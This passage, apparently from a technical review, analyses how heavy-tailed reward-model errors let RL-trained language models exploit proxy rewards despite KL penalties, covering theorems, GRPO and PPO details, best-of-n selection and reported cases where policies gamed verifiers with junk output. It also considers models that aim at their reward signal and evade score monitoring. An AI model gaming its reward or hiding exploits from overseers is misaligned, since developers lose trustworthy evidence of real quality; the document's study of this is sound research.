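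Even when rewards are bounded, outputs can also incur only a small KL penalty because they are fairly likely under the base policy. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, proved a result of this kind for base policies that imitate people by Bayesian prediction. In unfamiliar situations, such policies cannot confidently rule out simple behaviour.

Researchers on financial risk worked out the precise link between surprisal and KL divergence before RLHF existed. In *What's in a ball?*, Kruse, Schneider and Schweizer (2015) asked how large an expected loss could be if the true distribution lay within a given divergence of the assumed one. KL divergence equals the base surprisal averaged over the new distribution, minus the new distribution's entropy. For continuous quantities, surprisal is minus the log density. If the entropy is finite, the divergence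 is finite exactly when the average surprisal is.

For a normal distribution, the surprisal of a value x grows as the square of x, so any distribution at a finite KL divergence from it has a finite variance. For an exponential distribution, surprisal grows in proportion to x, so a finite divergence guarantees a finite mean. For a heavy-tailed distribution such as a lognormal or a power law, surprisal grows more slowly than x, and a finite divergence does not guarantee even a finite mean.

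For example, a distribution P whose chance of exceeding x is 1/x has an infinite mean, yet its KL divergence from the 1/x³ reward distribution is only 2 − log 3 ≈ 0.90 nats. A mixture that follows the original distribution 99% of the time and P the other 1% also has an infinite mean. Because KL divergence is convex, the mixture's divergence is at most 1% of 0.90, or 0.009 nats. Kruse and colleagues proved that, for the heavy-tailed models they studied, the worst-case mean is infinite under any positive KL limit. Their numerical example, on the severity of solar particle events for spacecraft, also had an infinite worst case under a KL limit. This failure is more extreme than the one in Theorem 1, where each mean is finite but can be arbitrarily high.

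### From scores to texts

Theorem 1 concerns a distribution of numbers, but RLHF penalises changes to a language model's output probabilities. Different texts can receive the same score, so a policy could in principle move far from the base policy without changing the distribution of scores. Kwa and colleagues' Theorem 3 shows that a policy can exploit a heavy tail without moving further from the base policy than the change in scores requires.

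The proof models text generation as a Markov decision process, in which an agent moves through a series of states by choosing actions. The state is the prompt and all the tokens written so far, and an action is the choice of the next token. Appending a given token to a given text always produces the same new text, so the only randomness comes from the policy's choices. The reward depends only on the finished text. Under these conditions, if the base policy's finished texts have heavy-tailed rewards with a finite mean, then for any M and any ε > 0, some policy has an average reward above M and a KL divergence from the base policy below ε.

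The proof starts by reweighting whole texts. Multiply the base probability of every text that scores above t by p/q, and that of every other text by (1 − p)/(1 − q), with p = c/t as before. The chain rule for KL divergence splits the cost in two:

KL between texts = KL between scores + average KL between texts that share a score.

Texts with the same score have the same multiplier, so their relative probabilities don't change and the last term is zero. The KL divergence over texts therefore equals the KL divergence over scores in Theorem 1.

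The remaining step is to turn the reweighted distribution over finished texts into a policy that writes one token at a time. After each partial text, the policy gives every possible next token its probability under the reweighted distribution, conditional on the text so far. Multiplying these conditional probabilities gives back the reweighted distribution. The policy needs only the text so far as input because there is only one way to build up a given sequence of tokens.

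Suppose the only texts scoring above 1,000 begin with three particular tokens, and the base policy gives each token a probability of 1 in 1,000 given the text before it. These texts then have a base probability of one in a billion, as in the second row of the first table, and the new policy must produce them 1% of the time.

| Next special token | Base probability | New probability | Contribution to KL (nats) |
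|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.1% | 1.1% | 0.016 |
| Second, after the first | 0.1% | 91% | 0.066 |
| Third, after the first two | 0.1% | 99.99% | 0.069 |

The new policy rarely starts one of these texts, but once it does, it almost always finishes. At the second and third tokens it diverges from the base policy by 6 or 7 nats, but this adds little to the total KL divergence because the policy seldom reaches those tokens. The total is 0.15 nats, the same as we found from the scores alone.

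Adding up the penalty token by token, as training code often does, gives no extra protection. Kwa and colleagues define their penalty as the average divergence per token, which can't be larger than the total, so the theorem holds for both versions.

Both conditions on the process matter. Theorem 3 doesn't apply to an agent that buys lottery tickets, because the same purchase can lead to different results. The agent's returns may have a heavy tail, but that tail comes from the draw, and no policy can make a ticket more likely to win. Similarly, if a rater's score for a given text varies at random, only the text's average score counts. The policy can't exploit a heavy tail in the rater's noise, because it controls only the text.

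The reward doesn't have to be heavy-tailed on every prompt. If it is on one prompt in a thousand, a policy can achieve any average gain by matching the base policy on the other 999 and gaining a thousand times that amount on the heavy-tailed one. Theorem 1 allows this at any KL divergence above zero, so averaging the penalty over prompts doesn't limit the average reward.

When a length limit caps the reward, the construction still works up to the cap, because the formulas for the reward gain and the KL divergence hold at each threshold separately. Suppose the base policy's average reward is 0 and once in a billion times it writes a text scoring above 1,000. Raising that frequency to one in a hundred adds at least 10 points to the average, with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats from the base policy, whatever the rest of the reward distribution looks like.

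### Where the extra reward comes from

Theorems 1 and 3 don't cover true utility, and a rise in proxy reward would be desirable if it came from better outputs. Corollary 1 of Kwa and colleagues adds the premise that true utility V has a light upper tail, so the heavy tail of U comes from the error X. Under that premise, there are policies whose KL divergence from the base policy goes to zero and whose average proxy reward goes to infinity, while their average true utility approaches a value no higher than the base policy's.

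This follows from Theorems 2 and 3. Theorem 3 provides the policies. Theorem 2, the guarantee for light tails, applies to V, so the average of V can exceed its base value only by an amount that goes to zero as the divergence does, and the rest of the gain must come from the error.

Suppose V is normal under the base policy with standard deviation 1, and U has the 1/x³ tail. By the square-root law, a policy at 0.15 nats can raise average true utility by at most 0.55, so error accounts for at least 14.4 of the 15 points gained. At 0.0003 nats, average true utility can rise by at most 0.024, so error accounts for nearly all of the 15 points.

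Unlike the theorem for light-tailed errors, the corollary doesn't assume that error and utility are independent. The limit on V depends only on V's own distribution and the divergence, so the extra reward can't bring a real improvement however X and V are related.

The premise about V is essential. If true utility also has a heavy upper tail, Theorem 1 applies to it too, and a small divergence does not bound its average. Let V and X be independent, each with a 1/x³ tail. One policy raises the chance that V exceeds 1,000 to 1%, and another does the same for X. Both gain 15 points of proxy reward at a divergence of 0.15 nats, so they score equally on the training objective, but only the first policy's gain is in true utility. Kwa and colleagues therefore describe true utility as undetermined in the general case.

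### An objective with no best policy

The theorems prove that, with heavy tails, there are policies whose penalised objective is above M − βε, where M can be as large as we like. The objective therefore has no maximum at any β, so none of these policies is the best one. Even at β = 1,000, the policy in the last row of the first table gains 15 points and incurs a penalty of only 0.3.

Useful policies can also reach arbitrarily high objective values. For example, suppose a policy is much better than the base policy and has a divergence of 5 nats from it. A mixture could follow this policy 99.9% of the time and, for the other 0.1%, draw from the base policy's outputs that score above a billion. If the reward has a 1/x³ tail, this adds about 1.5 million points to the average reward. Because KL divergence is convex, the mixture's divergence from the base policy is still less than 5.1 nats. If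 the true utility V has light tails on both sides, its average stays close to that of the better policy.

For any policy that is no better than the base policy, there is a useful one with a higher objective value, and vice versa. We therefore can't tell from the objective alone which kind training will produce, because that depends on how training searches for reward. Kwa and colleagues accept this, and describe the policies in their corollary as one family among many that score highly.

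### How bad "catastrophic" is

"Catastrophic" means only that the trained model is no better than the base policy, however high its scores. The model isn't necessarily harmful. If true utility V has light tails on both sides, Theorem 2 also limits how far its average can fall, so the average converges to the base policy's value.

If true utility V has a heavy lower tail, Theorem 1, applied to −V, shows that average true utility can fall without limit while the KL divergence approaches zero. For such policies to raise the proxy reward, harmful outputs must also receive high proxy rewards. Let W have the 1/x³ tail, and suppose that V = −W and X = 2W, so the proxy reward is U = W. True utility never rises above −1, so its upper tail is light and Corollary 1 applies. Each extra point of proxy reward lowers true utility by one point. At a KL divergence of 0.15 nats, the proxy reward rises by 15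 points and true utility falls by the same amount. If the policy instead raises the chance that W exceeds t = 10¹⁵ to t^(−0.8), true utility falls by 1,500 points at a KL divergence of less than a ten-billionth of a nat.

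## Whether training would find the exploiting policies

Since the penalised objective doesn't single out the exploiting policies, whether they appear depends on how training proceeds. Kwa and colleagues think the divergence is more likely to grow along with the reward than to shrink to zero. A larger divergence raises the upper bound on true utility, which could then also grow without limit.

### Exploiting and improving at once

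To see how an exploit affects the quality of a policy's other outputs, suppose the policy produces exploiting outputs, which score above a high threshold t, a fraction α of the time. The rest of the time it draws ordinary outputs from a fixed set of lower-scoring texts. No text belongs to both groups, so the divergence splits exactly:

KL(π‖π0) = (1 − α)·KL_ord + α·KL_exp − h(α),

where KL_ord and KL_exp are the divergences of the two parts from the base policy and h(α) = −α log α − (1 − α) log(1 − α). With U_ord and U_exp as the average scores of the two parts, the training objective is

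(1 − α)(U_ord − β·KL_ord) + α(U_exp − β·KL_exp) + β·h(α).

The ordinary outputs affect only the first term, so their best distribution doesn't depend on α or t. So at a fixed β, exploiting the reward doesn't remove the incentive to improve the ordinary outputs.

For example, let true utility be normal with standard deviation 1, and suppose the reward model scores ordinary outputs without error. At β = 0.5, the best policy raises average true utility by 2 at a divergence of 2 nats. If the policy also draws from the 1/x³ tail, so that the reward error exceeds 1,000,000 once in 100,000 outputs, the average proxy reward rises by another 15 points and the divergence by only 0.0003 nats. The gain in average true utility stays at about 2 unless the exploiting outputs are disastrously bad.

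After the penalty, however, that improvement in ordinary outputs adds only 1 point to the objective, while raising the exploit's threshold from one million to ten million at the same frequency adds 135. A policy with the more severe exploit and no improvement therefore scores far higher than one with the milder exploit and a large improvement.

### Objectives that favour exploitation

Kwa and colleagues nevertheless expect catastrophic Goodhart in many settings. Their cleanest case is an objective that applies a bounded function, such as the sigmoid σ, to the average reward:

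σ(E[U]) − β·KL(π‖π0).

The paper has a plus sign before the divergence, which must be a typo. The first term can't exceed 1, and exploiting policies can bring it as close to 1 as we like with almost no divergence. Any policy within 0.001 of the objective's highest possible value must therefore have a divergence below 0.001/β. At β = 0.1, that bound is 0.01 nats, which limits the gain in true utility to 0.14 standard deviations.

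This argument is sound, and its objective itself selects policies that are no better than the base policy. But it doesn't describe ordinary RLHF, which scores each output separately and then averages. Applying σ to each score before averaging would bound the reward and remove the exploit. The argument is more relevant to a developer who sets a target score and looks for the policy that reaches it with the least divergence from the base policy, because exploiting policies reach any target with almost no divergence.

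Developers more often cap the divergence or, like Ziegler and colleagues, adjust β to hold it near a target. A cap also limits average true utility when V is light-tailed, and Kwa and colleagues think true utility would probably end up near its base level. They support this with a toy model in which an AI can adjust the quality of its responses, how often it hacks the reward, and how large an error each hack produces. Once the divergence is at its cap, the AI can make these errors larger only by hacking less often or lowering quality. When hacks already supply most of the reward, hacking less often loses a lot of reward and lowering quality loses very little.

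Catastrophic Goodhart gives no numbers on this point, but we can supply some. Suppose true utility is normal with standard deviation 1 in ordinary outputs, hacks are outputs from the 1/x³ tail that score above 1,000, and the divergence is capped at 10 nats. The policy with the highest average reward then hacks in 52% of its outputs. Its other outputs are on average only 0.014 better than the base policy's, whereas a perfect reward would allow a gain of 4.5. If hacks instead score above 1,000,000, the best policy by reward hacks in about 26% of its outputs, and the others improve even less.

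So the toy model supports their conclusion about quality, but it also predicts obvious hacking. A KL target also steers training away from the nearly undetectable policies of Theorem 1. If a policy had a divergence of 0.0003 nats and the target was 10, the controller would keep lowering β until the policy moved much further from the base policy. The extra divergence might come from better outputs or from more frequent hacking, and in this model hacking raises the reward far more.

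Kwa and colleagues also argue that maximising the penalised reward by any route leads to very large proxy rewards, and that extreme optimisation of an imperfect proxy can lower true utility when quality and error trade off. They cite a 2021 model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell in which the two compete for limited resources. This is the weakest of their arguments, because it assumes the trade-off. The split objective above has no trade-off between separate outputs. One could still arise within a single output if the text that triggers the error replaces a good answer. It could also arise inside the network if learning to exploit some prompts changes the network's behaviour on others. We can't determine whether either happens from the tail of the error distribution.

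### Exploits that training never samples

These arguments all assume that training can reach the exploiting outputs. Reinforcement learning updates the policy using outputs it has sampled and scored, so a text it never samples has no direct influence. With the 1/x³ reward, the base policy produces an output that scores above 1,000 once in a billion samples. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on a large open model, describes thousands of steps of reinforcement learning. A run that scored 1,000 outputs per step for 5,000 steps would draw five million samples. If the policy stayed close to the base policy, the run would have a 0.5% chance of sampling any output that scores above 1,000.

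That makes the most extreme exploits implausible, but not milder ones. The highest score among five million such samples would typically be around 170. If training raised the chance of scoring above 170 to about 6%, average reward would rise by 15 points with a KL divergence of 0.68 nats. This is more than the 0.15 nats needed at a threshold of 1,000, but far less than the 112.5 nats needed if the reward were normally distributed.

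The one-in-a-billion figure also describes only the start of training. The exploit needs three particular tokens, each with a probability of 1 in 1,000. If texts with only one or two of the tokens score no higher than usual, training gets no signal from them and would need about a billion samples to find the exploit. If each token raises the score, a few thousand samples are enough to find the first. Training then makes that token common, and a few thousand more samples are enough to find the second. Whether partial versions of an exploit raise the score may therefore matter more than how rare the full exploit is under the base policy.

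Developers sometimes restrict sampling in ways that keep training from finding rare exploits. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports sampling only from the more probable tokens at each step, partly so that extremely improbable ones don't become targets for training. With a strict enough cutoff, a run would never sample a token with a probability of 1 in 1,000.

Training does find exploits that the policy can reach by sampling. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) used a small language model to check mathematical answers during reinforcement learning. The policy learned to pass the check by writing a single character, such as an opening brace, or a long stretch of meaningless text. Accuracy on the evaluation fell and training eventually collapsed. In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), a model earned its reward for correct formatting while leaving its reasoning section empty.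 When the researchers added a reward for length, some outputs repeated the formatting tags. These exploits were crude and easy to see once someone read the outputs, and they are not examples of rare outputs with enormous scores.

The forum post in which Kwa and Thomas first presented their result warned that someone who saw only the policy's actions might find it impossible to tell an exploiting policy from the base policy. A commenter objected that training would have to sample some of the extreme outputs to learn from them, and that if these rare outputs earned enough reward to reshape the policy, they should be trivial to catch as outliers. The post's author called this a fair criticism and changed "impossible" to "difficult".

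The objection seems right for exploits that are sampled during training. Typical scores are below 2. Even if an exploit scoring above 1,000,000 appears only once in 100,000 outputs, a log of the highest score at each step would show it about once every hundred steps. This works only if somebody checks the log and investigates before the policy changes much.

The commenter allowed one exception, which they considered speculative. A model might come to aim at its reward signal, work out how the reward function behaves, and then produce extreme outputs it had never sampled in training. The reply described a similar worry about future reinforcement learning that optimises better and is harder to inspect, such as an agent that simulates situations internally, though it said there was no particular sign of the field moving that way. In such a system, the number of training samples would no longer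 limit the search, and the log of scores would contain no sign of the problem until the model acted.

Kwa and colleagues' adversarial search on Starling is a modest version of this, because it optimises token sequences directly instead of relying on a policy to sample them.

### What practical algorithms change

Theorem 1 is about the average reward minus a KL penalty. Real training code optimises a slightly different objective, and some of the differences matter a lot when one output has an enormous reward.

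Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm for RLHF, uses clipping. It compares each token's current probability with its probability when the policy sampled it, and once the ratio passes an upper limit, it stops rewarding further increases for that sample. According to *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026), clipping is meant to discourage large moves away from the previous policy and to avoid samples whose high ratios would make the updates noisy. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) derives the exact gradient and shows that tokens above the limit contribute nothing to the reward term, though any KL penalty still applies to them.

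With an upper limit of 1.28 on the ratio, the value in the *GLM-5* (2026) recipe, one batch can raise a token's probability from 0.1% to roughly 0.128%. Reaching 90% takes about 28 such increases, and the policy has to sample the token each time. Clipping therefore prevents one lucky sample from transforming the policy. But it limits change from the previous policy, not from the base policy, so it slows the drift without capping the total. It also does little in runs that make only one update per batch, because the ratio is still 1 when that update is computed.

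The treatment of rewards matters more. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which many reasoning models use, samples G outputs for the same prompt and gives each one an advantage, a number that determines how strongly training raises or lowers its probability. The original version subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by its standard deviation. Suppose one output scores R and the others score 0. The mean is R/G and the standard deviation is R√(G − 1)/G, so the outlier's advantage is

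(R − R/G) / (R√(G − 1)/G) = √(G − 1).

R cancels, and no other set of scores gives any output a larger advantage. The maximum advantage in a group of 32 is 5.6. *Consolidating Reinforcement Learning for Multimodal Discrete Diffusion Models* (2025) observes that this design makes training less sensitive to the absolute scale of rewards.

Some newer versions subtract the mean but don't divide by the standard deviation. The table compares the two methods for one outlier in a group of 32.

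| Score of the outlier | Advantage, with division | Advantage, mean subtracted only |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.6 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 5.6 | 969 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.6 | 968,750 |

Theorem 1 relies on making an exploit rarer while making its score higher. This no longer works when training divides by the standard deviation, because a higher score adds nothing to the advantage and a rarer exploit gets fewer updates in its favour.

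Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't stop training from learning exploits that are already common. If 16 of 32 outputs exploit the reward equally, each gets an advantage of 1 and the others each get −1, so training keeps making the exploit more frequent. If just one output gets a huge reward, the other 31 all get an advantage of about −0.18, whether they are good or bad.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) recommends dropping the division for an unrelated reason, which is that dividing gives extra weight to questions the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. *DeepSeek-V3.2* and *Olmo 3* (2025) also subtract the mean without dividing, while *GLM-5* still divides. This does not expose *Olmo 3* to extreme scores, because its rewards all lie between 0 and 1. With an unbounded reward model, dropping the division would let a single outlier dominate an update.

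The KL penalty in GRPO also differs from the one in the theorems. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of estimating the divergence from samples. The usual GRPO estimate is correct on average, but the code adds it directly to the training loss, so the resulting gradient is not the gradient of the KL divergence.

Suppose training has made a text ten million times as probable as it was under the base policy. The true gradient of the KL penalty pushes its probability back down with a weight of log(10⁷) = 16.1, multiplied by β. In GRPO, according to Shah and colleagues' formula, the weight on each token is 1 minus the ratio of base to new probability, which never exceeds 1. GRPO's penalty therefore resists rare exploits much less than the true gradient would at the same β.

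Subtracting the penalty from the reward, as RLHF with PPO does, gave an unbiased gradient and better results in their mathematics experiments with two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. *DeepSeek-V3.2* keeps the penalty in the loss but corrects the estimate so that its gradient is unbiased.

### How recipes use the penalty now

Developers give several reasons for dropping the KL penalty when answers are checkable. The reason most relevant to reward errors, given in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, is that a rule that compares an answer with the correct one doesn't lose accuracy as the policy changes. Dropping the penalty also saves the memory and computation needed to run the base policy alongside the new one.

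*DAPO* (2025), an influential open recipe, argues that the KL penalty is unnecessary because a model learning to write long chains of reasoning will move far from its starting point anyway. It scores answers +1 or −1 by rule because reward models are prone to hacking. *F-GRPO* (2026) follows *DAPO* in setting β to zero.

Other reasons for omitting the KL penalty have little to do with reward errors. *GLM-5* removed it from its reasoning stage to speed up improvement. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a model for science and mathematics problems, was trained without it because two H100 processors didn't have enough memory for both the trained policy and the reference policy.

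*Olmo 3* is more informative because its training also covered open-ended chat, where another language model scored the responses. The model was trained without the KL penalty, and the paper reports neither over-optimisation nor instability. This is some evidence that a run can do without the penalty even when a fallible judge supplies part of the reward. However, the judge's scores lie between 0 and 1, which rules out the unlimited errors that Theorem 1 needs.

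Removing the penalty can destabilize training. In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training*, removing it easily led to collapse, and a coefficient as small as 0.0001 fixed the problem. That coefficient is too small to offer much protection against reward errors, since raising an output's log probability ratio by 20 nats would increase the penalty by only 0.002 points of reward. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that GRPO's error rose during training without a KL term when the only reward came at the end of the task. The term in that experiment measured divergence from the policy that had generated the latest samples, so the result concerns stability between updates rather than closeness to a base policy.

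Between keeping a fixed penalty and dropping it, developers have tried several compromises:

- *DeepSeek-V3.2* varies the strength by subject, and found that a weak penalty or none could work better for mathematics.
- *Scaling Up RL* (2025) keeps the penalty but periodically replaces the reference policy with a recent copy of the trained one, because the KL term can otherwise come to dominate the loss and stall learning.
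- *fg-expo* (2026) loosens the penalty when the model is failing on a batch and tightens it when the model is succeeding.

Replacing the reference policy changes what the penalty can guarantee. The policy may diverge only slightly between replacements, but these changes can add up to a large distance from the original base policy. The upper bounds for light-tailed errors depend on that total distance.

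Some developers still keep the penalty for its original purpose. *ReviewGuard* (2026), which trains a model to assist with peer review, uses a coefficient of 0.1 to prevent over-optimisation. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues warn that dropping the penalty risks reward hacking when a reward model or a language-model judge provides the score. They also note that the penalty slows training and may not improve performance.

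Some developers have changed the reward instead. *GLM-5*'s general stage combines rules, reward models that output a score, and language models that write evaluations, on the grounds that reward models are easier to hack and language models give noisier scores. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) does not use conventional scalar reward models. For tasks that are hard to check, the model being trained also acts as the judge, using written criteria. Its final stage trains a single model to minimise its KL divergence from more than ten specialist models. KL divergence is then the main training objective, and minimising it pulls the model towards policies that reinforcement learning has already changed. If a specialist had learned to exploit its reward, a small divergence from it would preserve the exploit.

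## Selecting high-scoring outputs without a KL penalty

Heavy-tailed errors can make optimisation fail even without a KL penalty. Suppose a developer draws outputs from the base policy, discards those with a proxy reward below a threshold t, and uses one of the rest at random. Kwa and colleagues take this procedure from the 2023 forum posts and use it as a second model of optimisation. It could describe an agent that takes random acceptable actions.

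In the KL results, useful and useless policies can both reach arbitrarily high objective values. The threshold model removes this ambiguity because each threshold t gives exactly one distribution of outputs, so we can calculate its average true utility. The KL divergence of that distribution from the base policy is log(1/P(U ≥ t)), which grows with t, whereas the policies in Theorem 1 stay close to the base policy. One drawback is that the results below assume error and true utility are independent.

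### One huge error is enough

If V and X are both standard normal, a total of 10 most likely comes from about 5 of each. That combination is 72 billion times as likely as a V of 0 and an X of 10. If their densities are instead proportional to exp(−√|x|), a V of 0 and an X of 10 is 3.7 times as likely as 5 of each. With heavy tails, a high total usually comes from one extreme value.

Now let V be standard normal and let X exceed x with probability 1/x³ for x above 1. V exceeds 10 about once in 10²³ outputs, and X exceeds 10 once in 1,000. Nearly every output that scores above 10 therefore has a large error and an ordinary true utility. The last column of the table shows the results when the error is standard normal instead.

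| Threshold t | Share kept, 1/x³ error | Average V, 1/x³ error | Average V, normal error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 0.99 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 9.5% | 1.28 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 1.1% | 0.77 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 0.11% | 0.31 | 5.1 |
| 100 | 1 in a million | 0.03 | 50 |

With the 1/x³ error, mild selection helps and strict selection undoes the gain. Theorem 5 of Kwa and colleagues proves that the average of V among the selected outputs returns to its base value as t grows, under these conditions:

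- V and X are independent, and V has a finite mean.
- X is subexponential. This means that, for large x, the sum of two independent errors exceeds x about twice as often as a single error does, because one of the two is nearly always responsible for the whole excess. Lognormal and power-law errors qualify, as do errors whose tails fall like exp(−x^a) with a below 1.
- V has a sufficiently lighter tail than X. For some p above 1, t^p·P(V > t)/P(X > t) goes to zero.

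The proof first notes that selection multiplies the probability of each value v by P(X ≥ t − v), up to a constant factor. It then divides the possible values of V into four regions. In the example, if t = 1,000, the boundaries can be −10, 10 and 990.

- **V below −10.** These outputs are rare to begin with, and they need an even larger error than the others to pass.
- **V between −10 and 10.** These outputs need an error of between 990 and 1,010. X exceeds 990 only 6% more often than it exceeds 1,010, so selection barely changes the relative probabilities of these values of V.
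- **V between 10 and 990.** Here V and X must both be unusually large. When X is subexponential and V has a lighter tail, this is much less likely than a single huge error.
- **V above 990.** V almost reaches the threshold by itself, but its tail is too light for this to happen often enough to matter.

Almost all selected outputs therefore fall in the second region, where V keeps its ordinary distribution. In the general proof, the boundaries move outwards slowly as t grows.

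The result fails without the requirement that p be above 1. Suppose the tail of V falls as 1/x^3.5 and that of X as 1/x³. At t = 10,000, about 99% of the selected outputs pass because of their errors. The other 1% have true utilities averaging about 14,000, which raises the overall average to about 140. As t grows, these outputs become a smaller share of the selection, but their true utility grows faster than their share shrinks, so the overall average keeps rising. If V has a sufficiently heavier tail than X, the roles reverse and the error returns to its ordinary distribution.

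If the error is independent of true utility V, selecting outputs that score above a threshold can't push average V below its base value, because an output with higher V can pass with a smaller error.

### Errors with very light tails

Theorem 6 covers the opposite case. It assumes that V and X are independent, V has a finite mean and no upper limit, and P(X > t + 1)/P(X > t) goes to zero as t grows. The average V among the selected outputs then grows without limit.

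To see why, compare outputs with V below some level c to outputs with V above c + 1. Outputs below c need an error above t − c to be selected, while those above c + 1 can pass with an error of t − c − 1. As t rises, the larger error becomes much rarer relative to the smaller one. A standard normal error exceeds 6 about 1/290 as often as it exceeds 5, and exceeds 11 about 1/40,000 as often as it exceeds 10. So however high we set c, and however common outputs with V below c were at first, their share of the selection falls toward zero.

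The theorem doesn't require V to have a light tail, but it excludes exponential errors, for which the ratio stays constant. If V is standard normal and X is exponential with mean 1, the average of V among selected outputs approaches 1. The average had the same upper limit for this pair under a KL penalty.

### Correlation among the top scorers

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, studied a similar selection method. They kept the top fraction α of options by measured score and asked how well the score still correlated with the true goal within that fraction. They call Goodhart's law weak when this correlation falls to about zero, and strong when it turns negative. Most of their results assume that the error is independent of the goal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops this assumption.

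With normal distributions, the correlation between the score and the true goal falls to zero very slowly as selection gets stricter. If goal and error have equal variance, the correlation works out to about 0.21 among the top one in a million outputs, compared with 0.71 overall. A low correlation among the selected outputs doesn't show that selection has stopped helping, because these outputs still average 3.5 standard deviations above the mean on the true goal, and stricter selection would raise that average further.

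One example uses an exponential error and a goal value spread evenly between 0 and 1. Once the threshold passes 1, every option needs some positive error to qualify. An exponential error exceeds the level it needs to reach by the same average amount, whatever that level is. Among the options that qualify, the score therefore gives no further information about the goal value, and the correlation between them is exactly zero. The average goal value also stays constant as the threshold rises further. It is 0.90 if the error has mean 0.1 and 0.58 if it has mean 1, compared with 0.5 for an option chosen at random.

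On average, a power-law error exceeds a threshold by an amount proportional to that threshold. With a 1/x³ tail, errors above 10 average 15. If options must score above 10 to pass, those with a goal value of 0 therefore score 15 on average when they pass. Those with a goal value of 1 only need an error above 9, and they average 14.5. Worse options thus score higher on average among those that pass, so the correlation turns negative. As selection gets stronger, the average goal value rises at first, then falls back towards its value without selection, so strong selection does worse than milder selection but not worse than none.

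When goal and error both follow power laws, the printed theorem gives a negative correlation whenever the goal has the lighter tail. But its formula is negative only if the goal's tail probability falls faster than the error's by more than one power of the score. This condition agrees with the one on p in Theorem 5.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also offer a rule for how selective one can safely be. If ρ is the overall correlation between score and goal, selecting a fraction smaller than about √(1/ρ² − 1) may be counterproductive. The limit is roughly the top half when ρ = 0.9 and the top 14% when ρ = 0.99. Selecting the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995.

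This is a useful warning that a high correlation doesn't justify strict selection, but a poor general rule. It comes from the case of a bounded goal and a heavy-tailed error. In its proposers' example with two power laws, the rule would limit selection to about 1 in 256, but harm begins only at around 1 in 4 million. With normal errors, the rule is far too cautious. At ρ = 0.9, keeping the top half raises true utility by about 0.7 standard deviations, while keeping the top one in a million raises it by 4.5.

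### Best-of-n

A common way to select outputs is best-of-n, in which a developer draws n outputs from the base policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. This is a form of threshold selection in which the second-highest score is the threshold. Once that score is known, the winner is a random base output that scores above it. The threshold rises as n grows, so the limits in Theorems 5 and 6 also apply to best-of-n.

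To find the KL divergence, rank each output by the fraction u of base outputs that score below it. Under the base policy u is uniform between 0 and 1, and for the winner it has density n·u^(n−1). The divergence is therefore

∫₀¹ n·u^(n−1)·log(n·u^(n−1)) du = log n − (n − 1)/n.

That is 1.8 nats for n = 16, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10.1 for n = 65,536. Earlier researchers often treated the formula as exact, but Beirami and colleagues proved that it is an upper bound. Mroueh extended their proof and showed that the formula is exact when every output has a different score and the scores are continuously distributed. Ties make the true divergence smaller.

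Unlike a KL penalty, best-of-n also limits how much more probable any output can become. An output can be selected only if it is among the n draws, so it becomes at most n times as probable as under the base policy. With n = 1,000, an exploit that the base policy produces once in a billion outputs is selected at most once in a million times.

This keeps the proxy reward from becoming extremely large. Zhang and colleagues proved that if the tail of the reward falls at least as fast as exp(−x^θ), the expected highest score among n draws grows no faster than (log n)^(1/θ), and that this rate can't be improved in general. The next table gives exact or closely approximated values of this expected score for four reward distributions on positive numbers.

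| Chance of exceeding x | One draw | Best of 1,000 | Best of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| exp(−x²) | 0.9 | 2.7 | 3.8 |
| exp(−x) | 1 | 7.5 | 14.4 |
| exp(−√x) | 2 | 58 | 209 |
| 1/x³ | 1.5 | 13.5 | 135 |

The bound doesn't cover the last row, because a power law eventually falls more slowly than exp(−x^θ) for every positive θ. In that row, the average highest score grows as the cube root of n. It is still below the third row's average at these sample sizes, but would eventually overtake it.

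### Why a slowly rising score proves little

Zhang and colleagues conclude that best-of-n doesn't show severe catastrophic Goodhart behaviour under rewards of this kind. Their bound supports this only for the proxy reward, because it contains no term for true utility, which can stagnate while the proxy rises slowly.

Suppose true utility V is standard normal and X is an independent error with the exp(−√x) tail. Going from the best of 1,000 outputs to the best of 1,000,000 raises the average score from about 58 to about 209, but lowers average true utility from about 0.08 to about 0.04. Selecting on V itself would raise average true utility from 3.2 to 4.9. By Theorem 5, average true utility tends to zero as the number of outputs n grows, even though the score grows no faster than (log n)².

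As with a KL penalty, a guarantee about true utility needs a limit on the error itself. If the error X always lies between −e and e, it can account for at most 2e of any gain in proxy reward, whatever n is. Mroueh's version of this argument gives a slightly tighter bound when n is small.

Kwa and colleagues simulated best-of-n with n up to 65,536. They gave true utility V a standard deviation of 2 and, where possible, the error X a standard deviation of 1, so that V accounted for most of the variation in scores. With normal errors, V rose throughout. In five of the six combinations with lognormal or Student-t errors, V rose and then began to decline at an n of around 100 to 1,000. In the sixth, it peaked near the end of the range. With errors from a Lévy distribution, whose tail is so heavy that its mean is infinite, V never rose much above zero.

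Theorem 5 doesn't apply to one of those declines, the one where V follows a t-distribution with ten degrees of freedom and X is lognormal. V has the heavier tail in that case, so its average must eventually rise again as n grows. That would happen only at an astronomically large n, so the limit doesn't indicate what a developer would see.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, found the same gap between limits and practice. They proved that when true utility has an upper limit and errors are independent, the outcome of best-of-n for large n depends on the error's tail:

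- With normal errors, average true utility approaches its maximum.
- With Laplace errors, which have exponential tails, it levels off part of the way up. The level is what KL-penalised training on a perfect reward would reach with β equal to the scale of the error.
- With heavy-tailed errors, it returns to the base average.

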